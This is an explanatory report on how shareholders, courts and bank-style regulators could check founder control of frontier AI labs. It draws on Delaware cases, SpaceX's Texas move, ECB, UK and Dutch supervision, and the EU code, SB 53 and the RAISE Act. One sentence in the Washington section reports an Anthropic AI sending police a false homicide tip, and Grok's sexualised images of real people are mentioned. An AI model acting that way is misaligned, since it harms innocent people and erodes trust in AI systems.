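- Support among those shareholders: 30 ÷ 39 = 77%

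The proposal fails by a wide margin, even though three-quarters of the outside votes support it. Independent directors might worry about their reputations after such a result, although the founder could keep re-electing them. Mutual funds already cast protest votes like these in director elections. Field and Lowry (2022) found that funds were less likely to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies, particularly where insiders' voting power far exceeded their ownership stakes.

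Such protests are uncommon in a company's early years. Fewer than 4% of newly public companies received a shareholder proposal in a given year, compared with about 17% of mature ones. SpaceX's shareholders may have even more difficulty, since Levine and colleagues warned that the company could use Texas law to make it harder to submit proposals and contest elections.

Large investors can also ask for private meetings with directors. These meetings are hard to study because outsiders seldom learn what anyone said. A founder has the most reason to listen to investors just before raising more money, which expensive labs have to do often.

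Selling shares puts less direct pressure on a lab than refusing to buy new ones. When a pension fund sells its stake, another investor pays the fund and the lab loses no cash. Enough selling could lower the share price, make the next fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. But many pension funds own shares through an index, so they will generally hold SpaceX or Anthropic as long as the companies remain in it. At Nvidia, market pressure helped restore the founder.

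### Can shareholders sue directors who ignored a danger?

Directors of Delaware companies can be personally liable if they make no serious attempt to monitor the company. This duty to monitor is named after Caremark, a health care company involved in a 1996 case. Shareholders must show that directors set up no system for learning about serious problems, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Poor judgement is not enough, and very few of these claims succeed.

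Two later cases made the duty more relevant to safety. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because safe food was essential to a company that made only food.

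In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had no regular way of hearing about it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case ended with a court finding the directors liable at trial.

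A frontier lab whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would look a lot like Blue Bell. Directors who fear a lawsuit might therefore demand test reports, ask questions and record the answers. This duty could discourage the kind of passivity OceanGate's board showed.

The duty is much less useful against a board that receives the reports and approves a dangerous release anyway. A safety committee that met every month and honestly misjudged a model would probably have met it. Courts have been more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring lawbreaking than for accepting a business risk, so a claim would be weaker if the release was legal.

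Lawsuits also come too late to prevent harm, and they don't compensate the victims. These are derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. The Boeing settlement, for example, went to Boeing rather than to the passengers' families. Even if shareholders won such a case, a founder with the votes could still replace the directors who had paid.

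### *Tornetta v. Musk*: control without a majority

Courts have sometimes recognised that an executive can dominate a board without having most of the votes. In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's main court for company disputes, found in *Tornetta v. Musk* that Musk had controlled Tesla's decision to award him up to $55.8 billion in pay, although he owned only about 22% of the company. The judge considered his ties to the directors and his status as a "superstar" chief executive whom they hesitated to oppose. She cancelled the package because the process had been unfair and Tesla's side could not prove the price was fair.

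Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the cancellation on December 19, 2025. According to Levine and colleagues, the court ruled only that cancelling the whole package was the wrong remedy, and noted that the justices had "varying views" on liability. It therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the finding that Musk had been in control.

The trial judge's approach comes close to a test for executive dominance because the judge considers whether the directors could realistically say no. It could apply to a chief executive with few votes if the board was afraid of losing that person. But judges use this stricter review when the executive has a conflict of interest, such as over their own pay. A founder who releases a risky model that would make money for every shareholder equally may have no such conflict, so the court would usually defer to the board.

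Delaware also narrowed the approach with a 2025 law. Someone who can't elect most of the board now generally needs at least a third of the votes to count as a controlling shareholder, so Musk's stake in the Tesla case would have been too small. Renta says the legislature acted after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both threatened to move their companies elsewhere.

### Why SpaceX's move to Texas matters

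SpaceX is now a Texas company, so Delaware's rules on directors and lawsuits no longer apply to it. Texas lets listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% of the stock for shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit, while in Delaware one share can be enough.

At SpaceX's listing value of $1.77 trillion, the maximum threshold would be enormous.

- Stake needed to sue: 3% × $1.77 trillion = $53.1 billion
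- Portion of a $1 trillion pension portfolio: $53.1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5.3%

The three pension systems that wrote to SpaceX together manage just over $1 trillion. Even if they could combine their holdings, they would need to invest about a twentieth of that in SpaceX to meet the threshold. Levine and colleagues thought it likely that only Musk could meet it.

Suppose leaked minutes showed that SpaceX's directors had never discussed xAI's safety tests, and a disaster then cost the company $30 billion. Shareholders could argue in Delaware that the case resembled *Marchand*, but a Texas judge might dismiss the suit, however strong the evidence, because nobody who wanted to bring it owned enough shares.

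Minimum stakes stop lawyers from finding someone with a handful of shares and suing in the hope of a quick settlement. At a $1 billion company, a 3% threshold would be $30 million in stock, which several large funds might own. At SpaceX, the same percentage blocks nearly all serious suits as well as the frivolous ones.

Levine and colleagues also objected to SpaceX's reported plan to send investors' claims under federal securities law to private arbitration. Investors could bring such claims against a lab that misled them about its safety record. Arbitration would prevent them from suing together as a class and would leave fewer public rulings for other companies to learn from.

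### Do investors want safety or only returns?

Giving investors more power would help safety only if they used it for that purpose. The pension funds' demands to SpaceX covered votes, directors, lawsuits and deals with Musk's other companies, but none concerned how xAI tests its models. Their letter came only a few months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. A more independent board could still improve safety, but that was not the funds' main argument. The Council of Institutional Investors told SpaceX that better governance might make its share price "more attractive and stable".

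Some investors may regard a safety mission as a drawback. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that investors could pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its duty to balance profit with a public benefit. Anthropic's share price rose after it delayed a training run, which suggests otherwise, but investors might react differently to a delay that lasted a year.

Pension funds do have a financial reason to care about harm to others, because they own a little of almost every large company. In the earlier example, a lab's shareholders would expect to gain $160 million from a release that would also be expected to cause others $360 million of damage. Suppose half of that damage fell on other listed companies, and a fund owned 1% of every listed company, including the lab. The fund would expect to gain $1.6 million from its stake in the lab and lose $1.8 million on its other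 holdings.

- Expected gain on the lab: 1% × $160 million = $1.6 million
- Expected loss on other companies: 1% × $180 million = $1.8 million

The fund would lose slightly from a release that made money for the lab, so it should oppose the release. A founder whose wealth was nearly all in the lab would have a financial reason to go ahead. This makes diversified investors more promising allies for safety than their letters suggest.

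Yet the fund's loss in this example is only $200,000, barely enough to pay staff to investigate the release. The calculation also leaves out injuries and deaths that do not reduce any listed company's profits. Fund managers who want to keep their clients may care more about matching rival funds this year than about a 2% chance of a disaster that would hurt every fund.

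## Should regulators examine who runs a lab and how?

A founder with most of the votes can ignore investors, but not a regulator with legal powers. Banking regulators already decide who may run a large bank, and some of them sit in on board meetings to see whether anyone challenges the chief executive. They greatly expanded this work after the 2008 financial crisis, when reckless decisions at banks hurt millions of people who had no say in them.

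### Fitness tests for bank directors

A bank in the euro area first checks its own candidate for chief executive or director, and its supervisor then makes a separate assessment. For the largest banks the supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB), working with national authorities. The law firm A&O Shearman lists the ECB's five criteria:

- experience
- reputation
- conflicts of interest and independence of mind
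- enough time for the job
- collective suitability, meaning whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs

Independence of mind is most relevant to this debate, because a director who always defers to the chief executive provides no internal challenge. *Supervision specialist*, a recruitment page from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), describes interviews of about 90 minutes with proposed board members. A supervisor says on the page that a genius is wasted on a board if they end up "kowtowing to the other members".

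Bank supervisors usually test directors when they are appointed, but can also do so when a sitting director changes role or new facts about them emerge. They can also test someone who plans to buy a large stake in the bank, so they look at powerful owners as well as managers. Under revised EU law, authorities can remove managers who do not meet the requirements, according to Mondaq's *Governance under CRD VI*.

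Some countries assess appointees only after they have started work, when a refusal is more disruptive. Large banks in those countries will have to apply at least 30 working days before an executive director or board chair takes up the post, according to the European Banking Authority's presentation *Public Hearing* (2026).

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain tries to stop executives from saying that a failure was somebody else's job. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, quotes the commission's warning that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

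The regime began in 2016 and works as follows.

1. The bank assesses a candidate for a senior job, such as chief executive, finance chief or chair of the board's risk committee, and applies to the regulators for approval.
2. It submits a statement of the person's responsibilities, and a map showing how all the senior jobs fit together. Somebody must be responsible for the bank's culture and somebody for its whistleblowing arrangements.
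3. The regulators approve or refuse the candidate. They can also attach conditions or a time limit.
4. If something goes wrong, they look up who was responsible and ask whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent it. They can fine people or ban them from such jobs.

In 2018 UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as whistleblowing. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job. The regulators could reach that finding from the record of what he did about the letter, without assessing his personality.

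#### Does it work?

About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, and 94% of senior managers agreed. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered 120 of some 1,500 firms, but a random sample of that size would normally give a result within about four percentage points of the true figure. A bigger concern is that firms were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules.

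Records of what the regulators did are less favourable. According to *PRA Report*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the PRA interviewed about 5% of applicants and had never formally rejected one. Some firms withdrew applications before a decision, and others may never have put forward a doubtful candidate, so the test could be keeping people out without formal rejections. The PRA also received only 16 reports of misconduct by senior managers in about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 approved posts.

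- Reports a year: 16 ÷ 4.5 = 3.6
- Approved posts for each yearly report: 7,850 ÷ 3.6 = about 2,200

The low number of misconduct reports could mean either that British bankers had become unusually well behaved or that banks were underreporting misconduct. The PRA listed misconduct reports among the areas where it was unclear that the regime was working as intended.

The government now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to let banks fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, though the people in those posts would remain personally accountable. Several firms had complained that the regime put off candidates from abroad, especially Americans, and AI labs would make the same complaint.

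### What the ECB expects of boards

A bank's board can fail to challenge its chief executive even when each director is individually suitable. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) states that the chief executive should not dominate the board's decisions in a way that could harm the bank. EU law already bars the chief executive from also chairing the supervising board.

The ECB also wants the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to report to directors without managers filtering what they say. It expects banks to get the board's approval before removing any of these people, and to record dissenting opinions in the minutes. It discourages chief executives from sitting through whole committee meetings, because directors may speak less freely in front of them.

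The European Central Bank's (ECB) warning signs include power concentrated in a few managers, a few board members dominating discussions, and a culture of fear that makes staff unwilling to report mistakes. None of these proves that a bank is unsafe, and the ECB considers each case separately. Its supervisors read minutes, interview people and periodically attend board meetings as observers. If a bank breaks a legal requirement, they can order it to improve its arrangements, impose fines, and reassess whether its directors are suitable.

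After receiving more than 1,000 consultation comments on the draft guide, the ECB decided to replace it with a report on good practices, due in early 2027. In the post *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, stresses that such guidance does not bind banks and that departing from it should not by itself trigger action. He also calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble at a bank. This leaves supervisors with a warning sign that they find hard to turn into a rule. In a 2024 speech, the ECB acknowledged that assessing risk culture takes judgement and that banks might wonder how it exercised that judgement.

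### Psychologists in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank goes furthest. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011, and hired organisational psychologists and change-management specialists, according to VoxEU. By about 2015 it had completed 52 reviews of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust companies. It keeps the findings on each institution confidential.

Supervisors usually start an examination because they already have a concern. They study documents, survey staff and interview board members, which takes about two months according to FINSIA, an Australasian finance association. They then watch a board meeting. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour & Culture* compares culture to an iceberg, with behaviour visible above the surface and the relationships and beliefs that explain it below.

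At one meeting, supervisors noticed the chief executive and finance chief whispering while the chair spoke. The chief executive sat well back from the table with folded arms, and another director kept looking out of the window. This behaviour would be weak evidence on its own, but it gave the supervisors a reason to question the board. Every member admitted afterwards that there was an atmosphere of distrust, which gave the supervisors something to act on.

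When a leader is dominant, DNB's supervisors assess whether that style, combined with a passive group around the leader, could lead to unbalanced decisions. If so, they tell the board, expect it to fix the problem, and check whether it has. They focus on groups and on how the chief executive interacts with them, and leave individual competence to the fitness tests.

#### What the Dutch supervisors found

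DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews examinations at 19 banks since 2015, nine of them outside the Netherlands. Most had tried to improve how they made decisions, for example by recording the opinions of their risk and compliance staff. But at about half, those staff were still not involved enough. Critical discussion was especially limited at banks that were optimistic about their own risk culture, which is a good reason not to rely on a lab's assessment of itself.

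At many of the banks, managers who wanted quick solutions gave staff the impression that bringing them a problem showed incompetence. Staff waited too long to raise problems, and senior managers received overly positive reports. This did not require threats, and an AI lab racing to release its next model could easily develop the same habit.

The improvements don't prove that the supervision worked. DNB mostly chose banks it was worried about, and some of them would probably have improved anyway. The review has no comparison group, and DNB was judging its own programme. DNB acknowledges several problems, including that detailed questions from supervisors may reinforce a bank's habit of rushing to fix symptoms. Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is also wary of concentrating too much on culture. He argues in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that behaviour is what matters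 in the end, and that "governance affects behaviors".

### What AI laws already require

Of the AI laws described here, the newest have started to regulate who is responsible for risks and how staff can object, but none tests whether a chief executive is fit for the job.

#### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Its safety chapter borrows heavily from banking. Under the chapter, executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors them. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process, and somebody such as the head of internal audit checks that it works.

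The code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. It suggests several signs of one: staff can challenge decisions about risk, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, the company acts on internal reports, and it does not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns about these risks to the authorities.

These measures would make it harder for a founder to avoid hearing bad news, but they do not give the overseeing committee a veto. A founder could listen to every objection, record it and release the model anyway, provided the company still met the code's other safety commitments.

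Two of the companies, xAI and Meta, are each controlled by one person. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models apply from August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it cannot remove an executive.

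#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how their internal governance makes sure they do. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

The law's whistleblower rules deal with executive dominance more directly. A lab cannot punish safety staff for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with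 that person, so a complaint about a founder can reach the board without going through the founder.

The protection is narrow, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on general employment law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so a warning about Grok's sexualised images of real people would probably not have qualified.

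The maximum penalty for breaking the law's transparency rules is also small, at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, based on the revenue Lévesque cites.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act omits the whistleblower rules in California's law, but it creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so the officials responsible for AI will be in the same department as officials experienced in examining boards.

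#### Washington

The federal government has mostly left the labs to regulate themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, reported in October that President Trump had no interest in new regulations and had endorsed a voluntary framework. Yet only weeks after that endorsement, the White House declared that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, a process it called "not optional". The declaration followed Anthropic's disclosure that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide.

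Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They may pass AI legislation, but it will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The existing proposal closest to this subject is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI industry workers who report security weaknesses or violations of the law. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

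### How much further could regulators go?

Banking practice and the existing AI laws suggest six further steps. They are in order of how much they would interfere with a company.

#### Disclose who can stop a release

A lab could publish a single page saying who decides on releases, who can block one, who can remove that person, and whether anyone used the power in the past year. This would take little effort and would provide information that is now missing. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, did not make clear who has the final say.

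Disclosure would not restrain a founder directly, and some labs might have to report that nobody can stop their chief executive. But customers, employees and government buyers could take that into account. A false report would also give regulators something definite to punish.

#### Protect more of the people who report dangers

Legislators could extend California's whistleblower protections to all employees and contractors, and to dangers below the catastrophic threshold. They would also have to fund investigators, or complaints could lead to no action, as happened with one about OceanGate.

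#### Name the responsible executives

Each lab would have to name the people responsible for testing, security, staff reports and the final release decision, as British banks do for their main risks. Regulators could then fine a founder personally, even if no shareholder can remove them.

A founder might use the rule to shift blame by naming a junior executive as responsible for safety while continuing to make the decisions. Regulators should therefore require the list to include anyone who can overrule the safety staff.

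#### Set a minimum for board independence

At the end of 2023, about 60% of non-executive board members at the euro area's largest banks were formally independent. Requiring a similar share at SpaceX or Meta would have less effect, because their founders can replace independent directors too. To make a difference, the rule would have to let other shareholders elect some directors, or at least require a public explanation when a director leaves.

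The ECB's advice on the heads of risk and audit may be more useful to a lab. If only the independent directors could dismiss the head of safety, that person would have some protection when reporting bad news, even if the directors were rather passive.

#### Test leaders' fitness

A fitness test could check a candidate's knowledge, conflicts of interest and record of honesty with regulators, but it should not try to measure personality. Recklessness is presumably uncommon, so even a personality test much better than any that exists would wrongly flag many people as reckless.

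Suppose regulators tested 50 lab executives, five of whom would take reckless risks. Suppose also that the test flagged 80% of the reckless executives and 20% of the others.

- Reckless executives flagged: 80% × 5 = 4
- Other executives flagged: 20% × 45 = 9
- Portion of flagged executives who are reckless: 4 ÷ 13 = 31%

More than two-thirds of the people who failed would not have deserved to. Measures that researchers use for chief executives, such as the size of their photograph in an annual report, would almost certainly do worse.

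Regulators would do better to start by examining the directors who oversee safety. These directors need enough expertise to question a test result and enough independence to disagree with a founder, and regulators can learn something about both from an interview. Refusing to approve one of them would also be far less disruptive than refusing to approve a founder.

#### Require a leader's removal

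The power to remove a chief executive is the regulator's strongest and the easiest to misuse. A founder removed from the role would keep their shareholder votes and could use them to install a loyal successor. Bank supervisors can examine large shareholders as well as managers, and an AI regulator would need similar authority over owners to make a removal effective.

A regulator would have to withstand the pressure that defeated the boards of OpenAI and Nvidia. It might hold out longer than directors could, because it does not depend on a lab's share price or on keeping the lab's staff, but the politicians who appoint it may be less willing to wait.

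### Can governments be trusted with this?

The federal measures against Anthropic and Trump's intervention at Nvidia give critics a strong argument against letting regulators supervise lab leaders. An administration that can do these things without any formal power over executives might use a fitness test to punish a founder who refused a military contract, or to protect a friendly founder whose company had ignored serious warnings. Founders would learn to please officials, which would not necessarily make them more careful.

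Banks also differ from AI labs in that governments insure their deposits and sometimes rescue them, which gives the public a direct financial stake. A bank needs a licence that its supervisor can withdraw, whereas American labs need no licence to train a model. Any agency examining labs would have to compete with them for the few people who understand the technology.

These are good arguments against letting officials judge founders' characters, but weaker ones against examining how labs make decisions. A court can check facts such as whether a tester objected, whether the chief executive replied and whether the tester still has a job. Supervisors who visit several labs can also make comparisons that no single board can, such as noticing that one lab has gone a year without a recorded disagreement while its rivals have had dozens.

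The retreats in Britain and at the ECB don't settle whether regulators should examine who runs a lab and how. Regulators probably both found that some of the rules were useless paperwork and gave in to lobbying by the banks. British ministers plan to keep personal accountability while cutting the approvals and forms around it, which suggests they think accountability is the valuable part.

Governments should begin by requiring disclosure, protecting people who report problems, and making labs name the executives responsible for safety, because these measures give officials little opportunity to favor particular labs. Fitness tests for directors who oversee safety could follow if an independent agency ran them, applied published criteria to every lab, and gave written reasons that people could challenge in court. Only a judge should be able to remove a founder, and only with proof of specific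 misconduct, such as lying to a regulator or punishing a whistleblower. That would sometimes leave a reckless but honest founder in charge, so the agency would also need the power to stop a dangerous release, whoever was running the company.

### What an examiner could look for

The table below combines the ECB's warning signs, the Dutch findings, the EU code and the corporate cases discussed earlier. No regulator has adopted or tested its contents as a set.

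| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do people object to releases, and does the decision-maker answer them? | Release files and board minutes | No recorded objections over many releases, or objections without a reply |
| Do objections ever change anything? | The original release plan and what the lab actually did | Every plan goes ahead unchanged |
| Do directors see what the testers wrote? | The testers' draft and the version sent to the board | Managers removed or softened the worrying parts |
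| Do directors meet safety staff without the chief executive? | Calendars and minutes | No private meetings in the past year |
| What happens to people who object? | Pay, promotions and departures over the next two years | They do worse than similar colleagues |
| Who can dismiss the head of safety? | Contracts and board minutes | The chief executive alone |
| How often does the lab waive its own safety rules? | A log of exceptions, with names and reasons | Frequent waivers, or no log |
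| Are staff comfortable raising concerns? | Anonymous surveys run by an outsider | Low or falling scores, especially among testers |

A lab could fake some of these. For example, its chief executive might ask a loyal colleague to raise a mild objection before each release and then accept it. Faking every question at once is harder, particularly if examiners also interview people who have left.

Examiners should also be careful about drawing conclusions from small numbers. Suppose six people objected to releases at a lab last year and three of them have since left, while 20% of their colleagues left over the same period. This could happen without retaliation. If each objector also had an independent 20% chance of leaving, three or more would leave about one time in ten. An examiner who suspects retaliation should phone all three and ask why they left before accusing anyone.
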